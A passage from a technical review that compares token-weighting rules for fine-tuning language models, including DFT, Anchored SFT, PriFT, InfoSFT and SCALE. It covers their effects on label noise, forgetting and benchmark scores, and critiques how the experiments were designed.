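(1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × (1 − p) + η

where p is now the probability of the correct label. The noise only shrinks the original loss and adds a constant, so the best possible model stays the same as long as the fraction in front is positive. With four options and 20% noise, it is about 0.73. NLL has no such guarantee. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the robustness of mean absolute error to the smaller gradients it gives to misclassified examples, whose labels might be wrong.

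A loss function with the right optimum doesn't help much if training can't reach it. Zhang and Sabuncu trained image classifiers from scratch on three datasets at various noise levels, and NLL beat mean absolute error every time. With 40% of the labels wrong, NLL averaged 81.9% over five runs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and mean absolute error averaged 67.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the averages were 48.2% and 9.0%.

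The results were similar with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while NLL exceeded that within seven. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) also describe mean absolute error as difficult to optimize and say that existing losses between it and NLL tend to underfit complex datasets.

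NLL did worse than mean absolute error in one of Zhang and Sabuncu's comparisons, scoring 62.4% against 74.3% on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. For that comparison, they trained a shallower network for 100 passes over the data and scored it at the end, long after it had begun to memorize the wrong labels. In the other experiments, they scored each network at the point where it did best on held-out data.

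A network trained from scratch has no prior knowledge, so it resembles the weak end of the continuum. These results suggest that −p outperforms the standard loss only when the labels are noisy and the model has prior knowledge of the task. Clean data contains few bad labels for −p to downweight. If the model lacks prior knowledge, its probabilities don't distinguish good labels from bad ones, so −p slows learning from both.

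This account covers mathematics only if noise means more than factual errors. DFT kept its full lead when Qian and colleagues trained a model on its own correct solutions, so wrong answers in the data can't be the main reason for it. The relevant noise is probably any token the model would do just as well without. Mathematics solutions contain many such tokens, unlike one-word puzzle answers, which contain almost none.

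### Hard problems with correct labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested DFT on data without wrong labels. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems and their solutions, and measured a problem's difficulty by its number of operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations so that it knew the format. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of various sizes, each with a single level of difficulty, and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

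With standard SFT, the best difficulty for training problems rose as the amount of data grew. Easy training problems improved the model on easy test problems but made it worse on hard ones. When there were too few hard training problems, the model got worse at every difficulty level, even though the training loss had converged.

DFT was less sensitive than SFT to problem difficulty. It beat SFT when the training problems were too hard for the size of the dataset, but its improvement levelled off sooner, and SFT overtook it once there was enough data. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to DFT giving more weight to tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. They argue that this limits the damage from a small, hard dataset but also how well the model can fit complex solutions.

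This complicates both accounts. DFT did better on hard problems, where the continuum would seem to favour SFT, even without label noise. This may be partly because the solution to a hard problem doesn't have to contain unlikely tokens. A model that knows the format can probably predict most of a long solution token by token and still fail to produce the whole chain correctly. The theorem can't capture this case either, because the damage comes from overfitting a small dataset, which happens after the first step.

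Dataset size also had the opposite effect in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where DFT outperformed SFT on medical questions only with the largest dataset. Neither experiment shows that DFT is generally better suited to small or large datasets.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁵ for DFT. A lower rate would also make a model change less when it trains on a small, hard dataset and learn less from a large one, so it could produce much the same pattern without any change in the loss. The pattern itself is fairly reliable because they averaged the results over three random seeds, but only a run of SFT at the lower rate could show how much of it comes from DFT.

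## Does rescaled fine-tuning preserve abilities outside the training data?

DFT doesn't reliably preserve a model's earlier abilities better than standard SFT. In one set of experiments, an instruct model trained with DFT kept slightly more of these abilities than it did with SFT at the same learning rates, but it also learned less of the new task. In another set, DFT caused more forgetting than SFT. The learning rate seems to affect forgetting more than the choice of loss. Nobody appears to have shown that DFT makes training on mathematics carry over better to other subjects.

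### Why DFT might forget less

Forgetting matters because many requests need several abilities at once. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives the example of MathIF, a benchmark that combines mathematics problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters. A model that gets better at mathematics but worse at following instructions can still fail these problems.

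The case for DFT starts with drift, the change in a model's output distribution during training. Drift is usually measured by KL divergence, an average log-ratio between the probabilities of two distributions that is zero when they are identical. If training makes a model certain of a token that it originally gave probability p, the new distribution's divergence from the old one at that position is −log p, which is about 4.6 for a token at 0.01 and 0.1 for one at 0.9. *PriFT* treats this number as a rough measure of how much the model must change to learn the token.

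Sabbaghi et al. and Zhang et al. both blame forgetting on the large changes to the model that come from training on unlikely tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies forgetting and uses DFT as a baseline, focuses on "confident conflicts", where the demonstration contradicts a confident prediction by the model. DFT gives the demonstration's tokens almost no weight in these cases. This suggests that a DFT model would stay closer to the original and forget less.

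### DFT can drift further than SFT

Measurements of drift suggest the opposite. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported severe drift under DFT in medical training, and *PriFT* found in a similar experiment that KL divergence rose quickly under DFT but stayed much lower under SFT.

*PriFT* also compared the probabilities that the original and DFT models gave to the response tokens in 64 held-out examples. The correlation fell to about 0.8 and the average absolute difference rose to about 0.18, mostly early in training. SFT changed the probabilities less than DFT did, and pushed likely tokens less strongly towards a probability of 1.

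The expectation fails because likely tokens also cause drift. In the earlier example, 60% of demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "therefore". The table shows how strongly, on average, the first group raises the logit for "so" and the second group lowers it.

| Model's probability of "so" | NLL, up | NLL, down | DFT, up | DFT, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
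| 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

When the model's probability is 0.6, it already matches the data, so the upward and downward pushes cancel under NLL. Under DFT, the upward push is stronger, so the probability rises even though the data contain nothing new. At 0.9, NLL pulls the probability back down strongly, while DFT still pushes it up.

This is the feedback loop described earlier. As "so" becomes more likely, "therefore" gets less weight and does less to keep the probability of "so" down. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes the same process across the dataset, with training concentrating on a shrinking share of the examples. Computing the weights once from the original model breaks the loop, and in *PriFT* this kept the divergence close to that of SFT.

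Another experiment in *PriFT* suggests that the drift destroys useful information. *PriFT* trained several models with DFT on different amounts of medical data and froze them. It then used their probabilities to weight the tokens when training a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 other examples. Token weights from the original model worked best. Those from a model trained on only 2,000 examples were much worse, and after enough training, the frozen models produced worse weights than ordinary DFT. The token weights deteriorated less when the frozen models were trained with SFT instead.

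However, a model can drift without losing useful abilities. One that always writes "so" instead of "therefore" has lost nothing that most users would miss. *PriFT* appears to measure drift with the version of KL that averages over the original model's predictions, which is very sensitive to alternatives that become unlikely after fine-tuning. If the model moves from 60/40 to 99/1 in the example above, this version gives a divergence of about 1.2, while averaging over the fine-tuned model's predictions gives about 0.5.

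The evidence is also narrow because both papers measured drift during medical training, and *PriFT* followed the setup of *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Forgetting depends on how much the model changes on unrelated prompts, and neither paper measured that. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* used only the medical part of MMLU for the test it calls out-of-domain. Even on this closely related test, DFT went from harmful to helpful as the training set grew, as it did for the medical average.

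### How much does each method keep for the same gain?

A fair comparison has to measure both the new task and the old abilities, because a model that learns nothing new also keeps its old abilities. The best evidence comes from Sabbaghi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 2,700 chemistry questions. They trained ten models for each loss, using five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and either one or two passes through the data. To measure retention, they averaged each model's scores on HumanEval, IFEval and MATH-500.

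At the same settings, DFT retained more of the old abilities than SFT in seven of the ten comparisons, but SFT learned more chemistry in nine. On average, DFT scored 1.2 points higher on the old abilities (74.9 against 73.8, with the difference calculated before rounding) and 4.1 points lower on chemistry (58.3 against 62.4).

Much of DFT's retention advantage could therefore come from learning less. To account for this, the next table shows the best retention score among models that reached a given level of chemistry accuracy.

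| Chemistry accuracy of at least | Best retention, SFT | Best retention, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| 60% | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| 65% | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| 68% | 72.7 | No model reached this |

The two losses are practically tied when the gain in chemistry is modest, but SFT is ahead when the gain is larger. SFT's best model scored 69.6% on chemistry, compared with 66.5% for DFT's best. Only one DFT model passed 65%, so the 2.8-point gap in that row could easily change with another training run. Still, these results are no evidence that DFT offers a better tradeoff when a developer wants the model to learn as much of the new task as possible.

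The same group's tool-use experiment shows a similar pattern. Among models with 66.0% accuracy on the new task, the best retention score was 76.6 for DFT and 75.2 for SFT. At 67.0% accuracy, the best score was 68.0 for DFT and 69.8 for SFT, and only SFT reached a higher accuracy. The test has 97 requests, so the difference between 66.0% and 67.0% is one request.

DFT's retention advantage over SFT is almost entirely in mathematical ability. Averaged over all settings, its MATH-500 score was 3.2 points higher than SFT's after chemistry training and 5.2 points higher after tool-use training. The largest gap came after one pass of tool-use training at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, when the SFT model scored 55.2% and the DFT model scored 73.4%. That gap is too large to be noise from the choice of test problems. But if the group sampled these answers at random, some of the apparent retention may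 come from DFT making fewer sampling errors, which also inflated its lead after mathematics training.

### Forgetting after mathematics training

Zhang and colleagues found no advantage for DFT in preserving abilities outside the training data. They also tested the three 7B models from their DeepMath experiment on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The scores below are averages of the two tests.

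| Starting model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.8 | 59.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 57.4 |

The instruct model's score fell 5.7 points with DFT and 1.9 with SFT. Learning more mathematics can't explain DFT's larger drop, because the two methods gave almost the same mathematics scores. The paper's appendix gives different results for this model, 56.9 for SFT and 50.5 for DFT, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But DFT did more damage than SFT in both sets of results, and on both tests in the appendix.

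*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* found the opposite for the same instruct model, with DFT scoring one point higher than SFT on other domains. The two experiments used different tests, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. If they chose the rates that gave the best mathematics scores, DFT may have had a higher rate than SFT, which could explain its extra forgetting.

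Changing the training solutions had a more consistent effect than changing the loss. When Zhang and colleagues used SFT on solutions adapted to each model's own style, the instruct model averaged 60.3 and the reasoning model 60.2. Both averages are higher than with either loss on the original solutions, although the instruct model still fell short of its starting score.

Liu and colleagues also meant their arithmetic experiments to test whether DFT reduces forgetting, but the experiments can't answer this question because the DFT runs used a lower learning rate than the SFT runs.

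### The learning rate matters more than the loss

Reported forgetting after SFT varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports an average loss of 33 points, while most of the losses above are below 6 points. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that training settings can account for large differences of this kind.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry and tool-use tasks that Sabbaghi and colleagues used, and on bar exam questions. They measured retention on nine kinds of ability, including coding, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. On tool use, they compared two SFT settings over three seeds. The setting with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.0 point lower on the new task but kept 9.3 points more of the old abilities.

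Choosing settings only for their accuracy on the new task can therefore make a model lose more of its old abilities. On chemistry, SFT scored 2.2 points higher on the new task under this rule than under one that weighted the new task and retention equally, but its loss of old abilities rose from 1.4 points to 8.5.

Joshi and colleagues compare SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides it token by token. The comparison doesn't include DFT, so it doesn't show how much a well-tuned DFT model would forget. But it does show that comparing losses at a single learning rate, or at rates tuned only for the new task, can't establish which loss causes less forgetting.

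The chemistry experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues does include DFT, and the learning rate has a large effect there too. Raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the retention score by 5.6 points with SFT and 6.8 with DFT, averaged over one and two passes. Switching between SFT and DFT at the same settings changed the average by only 1.2 points. A developer worried about forgetting should probably try a lower learning rate before trying DFT.

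More training sometimes reduces forgetting. In four of the five comparisons at the same learning rate, a second pass of SFT through the chemistry data improved both chemistry accuracy and retention. With DFT, retention improved in only two of the five. The changes are mostly small, but they suggest that results after one pass can be a misleading guide to the effects of longer training.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a run would forget a lot. Neither the training loss nor several measures of how far the parameters had moved distinguished these runs from the others. They didn't track KL divergence in these tests, though it might have worked better. Their result still makes it risky to infer forgetting from the size of the parameter change alone.

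They saw most of the forgetting on tasks where the model had to write out an answer, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. Fine-tuning may therefore often make knowledge harder for a model to use in a valid response, rather than erase it. All three of Sabbaghi and colleagues' retention tests require written answers, so they provide little evidence about whether DFT protects stored knowledge.

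### Does mathematics training help in other subjects?

Ren and colleagues found that eight passes of standard SFT on mathematics also improved programming performance. The question is whether DFT makes this kind of transfer larger or more reliable.

The closest test is of the base model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where DFT had no advantage over SFT. The model's MMLU score rose from 56.9% to 66.2% with SFT and to 65.9% with DFT, while its ARC-Challenge score fell from 39.7% to 38.0% with both. The MMLU gain may not be transfer, because the questions include mathematics and the model may just have learned to answer in the right format.

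DFT did better than SFT on code in Wu and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, but UltraFeedback includes some coding prompts, so the gain isn't transfer from mathematics. Most other studies of DFT test each model only on the subject it was trained on.

The obvious next experiment is to repeat Ren and colleagues' mathematics training with DFT, at several learning rates and for the full eight passes, and then test the models on programming. It isn't clear which loss would better preserve programming ability. Eight passes would give DFT more time to learn the unlikely tokens that it gives little weight at first, but would also give the feedback loop more time to narrow the model's output.

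## Do other weighting rules avoid the failures?

Some other weighting rules avoid the failures, at least in their designers' own tests. The best-supported ones tie the fine-tuned model, or its token weights, to the original model, and they beat both DFT and standard SFT on medical questions. Rules meant to recover useful but unlikely tokens have a more mixed record. In a test on an unfamiliar answer format, standard SFT beat both DFT and one of these newer rules.

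Most of the rules multiply each token's loss by a weight m and treat m as a constant when computing the gradient:

L = −Σ m log p

Standard SFT sets m = 1, and DFT sets m = p.

### Tying the model to its starting point

Anchored SFT, the method that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes, adds a penalty for drift to the DFT loss:

L = L(DFT) + λ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the original model's next-token distribution, π is the current one, and λ is the penalty strength, usually 0.05. The penalty grows when the current model gives very little probability to tokens that were plausible under the original model.

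In the "so" and "therefore" example, if the original model matches the 60/40 split in the data, DFT alone pushes "so" towards 100%. With Anchored SFT's penalty, the probability of "so" settles at about 91% for λ = 0.05 or 85% for λ = 0.1, still well above the 60% in the data.

Its best results are on medical questions, where DFT did worse than SFT with the two smaller datasets. These are the average scores for LLaMA-2-7B, which started at 31.38:

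| Examples | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

Anchored SFT scores highest at every size, but ten times as much data doesn't improve its score. Training seems more likely to have made the model better at using knowledge it already had, since more examples should help if it were mainly learning medical facts.

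In the column for SFT with a KL penalty, scores are 2 to 5 points lower than for SFT alone, which is puzzling. The distribution that minimizes the combined loss is (d + λπ₀)/(1 + λ), where d is the distribution of the training data and π₀ is the original model. With λ = 0.05, that is only about 5% of the way from d to π₀, so the penalty should barely affect SFT. Either this baseline used a much larger λ or the scores vary a lot between runs.

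A rival group repeated the main result. *PriFT* reports 42.40 for Anchored SFT after one pass through 100,000 examples, compared with 33.52 for SFT and 31.59 for DFT. Anchored SFT also narrowly beat the group's own methods. The rerun copied much of the original setup, but the group had no incentive to make Anchored SFT look good.

Anchored SFT also improved all five models in the original paper's medical tests with 10,000 examples, whereas DFT made all five worse. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B to 13.4 on Qwen2.5-32B.

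The same paper's code experiment used LLaMA-2-7B and 10,000 training examples. The average over four benchmarks rose from 20.3 to 26.4 with SFT and 27.0 with Anchored SFT, but fell to 19.8 with DFT. The penalty prevented DFT's drop but gave no clear advantage over SFT.

The main drawback is memory use. Keeping a second copy of the model for the penalty raised it from 39 GB to 88 GB during training, and training took 24% longer. A LoRA version can compute both distributions from one copy by switching the added parameters on and off. It needed only 41 GB and scored 39.45 on the medical tests.

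### Taking the weights from the original model

*PriFT* proposes two rules that break DFT's feedback loop by computing the weights before training starts. PriFT-prob is the frozen version of DFT discussed in earlier sections. If p₀ is the original model's probability for the demonstrated token, its weight is

m = p₀

PriFT-mass instead decides whether to keep or drop each token. It adds up the original model's probabilities for the demonstrated token y and every token v that was no likelier:

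u = Σ p₀(v), over all v with p₀(v) ≤ p₀(y)

The weight is 1 if u is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The original model's most probable token always has u = 1, even when its probability is low, so this rule can give full weight to tokens in difficult passages that DFT would weight close to 0.

The frozen weights require one extra pass through the data. This adds about a third to the computation for one pass of training, or a sixth for two passes. Storing one number per token is enough, so the original model doesn't have to stay in memory.

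*PriFT* compares these rules with several others under the same training settings. One of them, TALR, raises p to an adjustable power and keeps every weight at 0.01 or above. Another, In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), compares a token's probability with the model's overall uncertainty. The mathematics scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and those measured after training are averages of three runs. The scores in the other columns come from single runs.

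| Rule | Mathematics, average@16 | Mathematics, pass@16 | Code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.95 | 64.12 | 51.83 | 45.97 | 31.38 |
| SFT | 23.28 | 55.29 | 43.86 | 42.46 | 33.52 |
| DFT | 36.31 | 55.02 | 42.19 | 40.08 | 31.59 |
| TALR | 36.57 | 58.73 | 43.73 | 40.04 | 35.73 |
| IDFT | 35.84 | 53.40 | 44.66 | 42.26 | 35.26 |
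| Anchored SFT | 35.97 | 62.23 | 47.60 | 45.27 | 42.40 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.22 | 68.49 | 55.25 | 42.98 | 38.11 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.82 | 68.72 | 55.15 | 46.28 | 42.03 |

In the repeated mathematics runs, DFT beats SFT by 13 points, far more than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.4 for each method. Anchored SFT matches DFT on single answers and recovers 7 points of pass@16. Only the two PriFT rules raise pass@16 above the original model's.

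PriFT-mass does better on pass@16 than we would expect from the two-word example. In that example, "therefore" has u = 0.4, so the rule drops it and trains only on "so", which should concentrate the output at least as much as DFT does. But *PriFT* found much less concentration with PriFT-mass than with DFT, so the example is too simple to predict the rule's effect.

On code, much of PriFT-mass's advantage comes from not making the model worse. It leaves the Coder model about where it started, while SFT and DFT lower its performance. The Qwen3 model seems to improve on the harder problems, with its score on the sixth version of LiveCodeBench rising from 28.34 to 37.25. But the test cut answers off at 2,000 tokens, so if the original model often ran past that limit, part of the gain could come from learning to write shorter answers.

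Different effective learning rates don't explain the mathematics results. With each rule's weights rescaled to average 1, PriFT-prob still scored 2 to 4 points higher than DFT on average@16 and 10 to 14 points higher on pass@16.

The PriFT rules also avoid much of DFT's weakness as a starting point for RL. After the same RL training, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 47.65 when it started from PriFT-mass, 5 points more than from SFT and 8 more than from DFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-mass led SFT by 7 points and DFT by 4.

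The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of weighting rule. Standard SFT on ScaleQuest-Math, whose examples come from a model in the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 40.08. PriFT-mass scored about the same when trained on NuminaMath-CoT, with 40.67 in the main run and a mean of 39.82 over three runs. Using PriFT-prob on ScaleQuest-Math raised the average score to 46.70.

### Tokens the model finds unlikely

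Frozen weights are a drawback when the training material is new to the model. Under DFT, a token that starts at p = 0.0001 gains weight if it becomes more likely, but under PriFT-prob its weight stays at 0.0001. *PriFT* leaves tasks where the model has little prior knowledge to future work.

Two other rules try to judge unlikely tokens more carefully. InfoSFT, from Sabbaghi and colleagues, uses

m = p × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p)), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

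The weight peaks near p = 0.57 and reaches zero at 0.93, so the model stops training on tokens it already predicts well. The group chose 0.93 because models give the tokens in their own correct answers an average probability between 0.90 and 0.95.

IDFT, from Zhang and colleagues, compares log p with the entropy H of the model's prediction:

m = p^γ, where γ = exp(−φ) and φ = log p + H

If a token is less likely than expected from the entropy, φ is negative and the weight falls below p. If it is more likely, the weight rises above p.

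Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 2%. The model might be confidently wrong, giving 98% to another token, as in the earlier example of "Sydney" and "Canberra". Or it might be uncertain and give 50 tokens 2% each. The rules treat these cases very differently:

| Rule | Weight when confidently wrong | Weight when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PriFT-prob | 0.02 | 0.02 |
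| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 |
| InfoSFT (largest possible weight 1.31) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| IDFT | Below 0.0001 | 0.02 |

PriFT-mass can learn from the unlikely token when the model is uncertain, but it can't directly correct a confident mistake. IDFT never gives an unlikely token more weight than DFT does, whether the model is uncertain or confidently wrong. InfoSFT gives the token the same weight in both cases, about a third of what it gives a token at p = 0.9. Under DFT, that ratio is about a fiftieth.

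Sabbaghi and colleagues derive their rule, InfoSFT, by finding the small update that brings the model closest to the full range of good answers, rather than to the one answer in the dataset. The ideal update would move each token's probability to the value an expert would give it. Since that value is unknown, InfoSFT uses the same constant in its place for every token.

The proof that this is nearly optimal assumes that every demonstrated token has a probability below about 0.13 (0.93/e²). In mathematics data, the average probability is close to 0.8, and InfoSFT gives its largest weights to tokens well above the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most tokens in the main experiments, and the evidence for the rule comes from its scores.

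On mathematics, InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT under greedy decoding. On code, it recovered most of what DFT lost when the model had several attempts at each problem. With eight attempts per HumanEval problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.3% after SFT, 54.4% after DFT and 64.6% after InfoSFT.

InfoSFT was less successful at teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the unfamiliar "think" format. The table also includes models trained with SFT for one pass and then with another rule.

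| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 16.3 | 33.3 |
| SFT, one pass | 49.2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| SFT, two passes | 52.4 | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| DFT | 38.1 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| InfoSFT | 47.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| SFT, then DFT | 33.6 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 50.9 | 20.8 | 50.0 |

A first pass of SFT should make the new format likely enough for DFT to learn it, but switching to DFT lowered the AMC score by almost 16 points, so unlikely format tokens can't be DFT's only problem here. Switching to InfoSFT worked much better, but its lead over two passes of SFT on AIME pass@8 is only two problems out of 30.

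IDFT has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues prove that φ is the best detector of text from outside the model's own distribution, but only among scores that add a correction to log p. They also write that φ averages −KL on outside text, so its average there should always be negative. This leaves out the difference in entropy between the model and the outside text. If a model gives "so" a probability of 60% and another word 40%, and every demonstration uses "so", φ averages about +0.16 even though the distributions differ.

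*PriFT* reports that IDFT beat SFT by 1.7 points on medicine and 0.8 on one code model, but scored slightly below SFT on the other. IDFT matched DFT on mathematics, with similarly poor pass@16. Anchored SFT did better than IDFT on everything except single-answer mathematics, where they tied.

Group Fine-Tuning, the method in *GFT*, sets m = p when p is below a chosen threshold and m = 1 when it is above. In the "so" and "therefore" example, the model would settle at the 60/40 split in the data, as it does with NLL, as long as both words' probabilities stay above the threshold. Tokens below the threshold get the same small weight as under DFT, so this rule wouldn't help with rare facts or formats.

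### Using the surrounding text

The rules so far judge each token at its own position. Tang and colleagues found that unlikely tokens in biomedical text are often important when they occur close together, so their Balanced Fine-Tuning also considers the neighbours. If C is the average probability of the demonstrated tokens in a window of up to 256 tokens, the weight is

m = min(1, p/C)

A token with probability p = 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.11 in an easy passage, where the window average C is 0.87, but 0.50 in a hard one, where C is 0.20. The method then multiplies the loss for the whole response by s = 1 − min C, where min C is the lowest window average in the response, so responses with a very hard passage count for more.

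On VCWorld, the test of how drugs affect genes, the 70B model scored 69.6% with Balanced Fine-Tuning, compared with 56.2% for SFT and 49.0% for DFT. Over three training runs, Balanced Fine-Tuning's worst score (67.9%) was higher than SFT's best (57.8%). The token weights account for most of the gain, since the model scored 66.0% with them alone and 59.6% with the response weights alone.

Balanced Fine-Tuning also beat SFT by almost 12 points when both trained on human-written gene summaries, so the result doesn't depend on synthetic answers. A later round of GRPO raised the Balanced Fine-Tuning model's score to 73.6% but lowered the scores of the SFT and DFT models. This is the clearest case of a weighting rule fixing DFT's failure on biological reasoning, although the evidence comes from a single group.

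Balanced Fine-Tuning does cause some forgetting. On two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, Tang and colleagues found that it caused somewhat more than DFT, which caused the least, but less than SFT. The gene results depend on keeping long responses intact, since halving the length limit to 2,048 tokens lowered the VCWorld score to 67.1%.

### Importance-weighted SFT

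Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) weights a whole response τ by

m = q(τ)/π_ref(τ)

where π_ref represents the source of the demonstrations and q is another distribution that the developer chooses. Moving q closer to the current model makes the loss a tighter bound on the RL objective, but it can make training less stable.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, iw-SFT beat DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 39.60 to 37.15, but lost on the other four base models, so it isn't a dependable improvement over DFT in mathematics. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that iw-SFT avoided DFT's drop on code, averaging 25.7 compared with 19.8 for DFT, but SFT scored slightly higher than both.

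The medical result for iw-SFT is unclear because the same paper reports two averages for LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 examples, 33.04 and 36.34. The first is slightly below SFT and the second is about three points above it. Both are well below Anchored SFT, which took 0.65 hours to train, compared with 8.3 for iw-SFT.

### How much do the comparisons prove?

Most of these scores come from researchers comparing their own method with baselines they ran themselves. These researchers may understand their method better, spend longer tuning it, or choose tasks that suit it. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose 0.93 partly because it was close to the best value in their benchmark comparison. *PriFT* used λ = 0.05 for Anchored SFT, although values around 0.1 did best in the original paper's sweep.

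Rankings also differ between research groups. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TALR scored half a point above DFT in *PriFT* but almost five points below it in Li, He and colleagues' experiments. In the Anchored SFT paper's run with 100,000 examples, the method beat DFT on mathematics by 3.7 points, based on recomputed averages. *PriFT* tested it on different models, where it tied with DFT on one and trailed by 1.4 and 3.6 points on two others.

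A lead of less than about five points over another reweighting rule is therefore weak evidence that the leading rule is better. The leads are larger for Anchored SFT over SFT on medicine, the PriFT rules on pass@16, and Balanced Fine-Tuning on VCWorld. Only the Anchored SFT result has support from a rival group.

### Is token weighting the right thing to change?

Li, He and colleagues argue that any rule of this kind can make a harmful update smaller, but can't reverse one that the model has already learned. This is because, when the weight isn't negative, training on a token directly raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers the others, or does nothing. They acknowledge that this applies only to the direct effect of a weighted token loss, since updates on other tokens can still undo the change. The argument also doesn't cover Anchored SFT's KL penalty.

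Their alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT using LoRA and then freezes the result. For an input h, a layer of the fine-tuned model outputs Wh + ΔWh, where W holds the original weights and ΔW is what fine-tuning added. SCALE changes this to

Wh + λΔWh

It trains a small gate to choose λ for each token and layer. A value between 0 and 1 weakens what the model learned, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. It trains the gates only to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, with no reward for matching the demonstrations.

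SCALE averaged 37.84 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 32.81 for DFT and 15.47 for the SFT model it started from. It also beat DFT 43.60 to 37.52 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 36.57 to 34.66 on Qwen3-4B-Base. But SCALE's main results use the best test score for each model from gates trained with 42 different ranges of λ, which inflates its scores. Repeating the 1.5B experiment with three seeds gave almost the same average, but those runs used the range that had already scored best.

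The 22-point gain over SFT on the 1.5B model is far too large for that choice to explain. Training the gates to match the demonstrations gave only 16.17, so nearly all of the gain came from minimizing entropy. The first stage used the standard loss on every token, including the unlikely ones, so SCALE outscored DFT by making an ordinary SFT model more certain. This supports the view that much of DFT's gain comes from concentration.

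It also means SCALE may share DFT's weaknesses. The group's own analysis shows that lower entropy helps when the model already favours the right answer, but strengthens the error when the model favours a wrong one. Their mathematics scores are all average@16, which can't show whether the gates reduce the number of problems the model can solve in several attempts.
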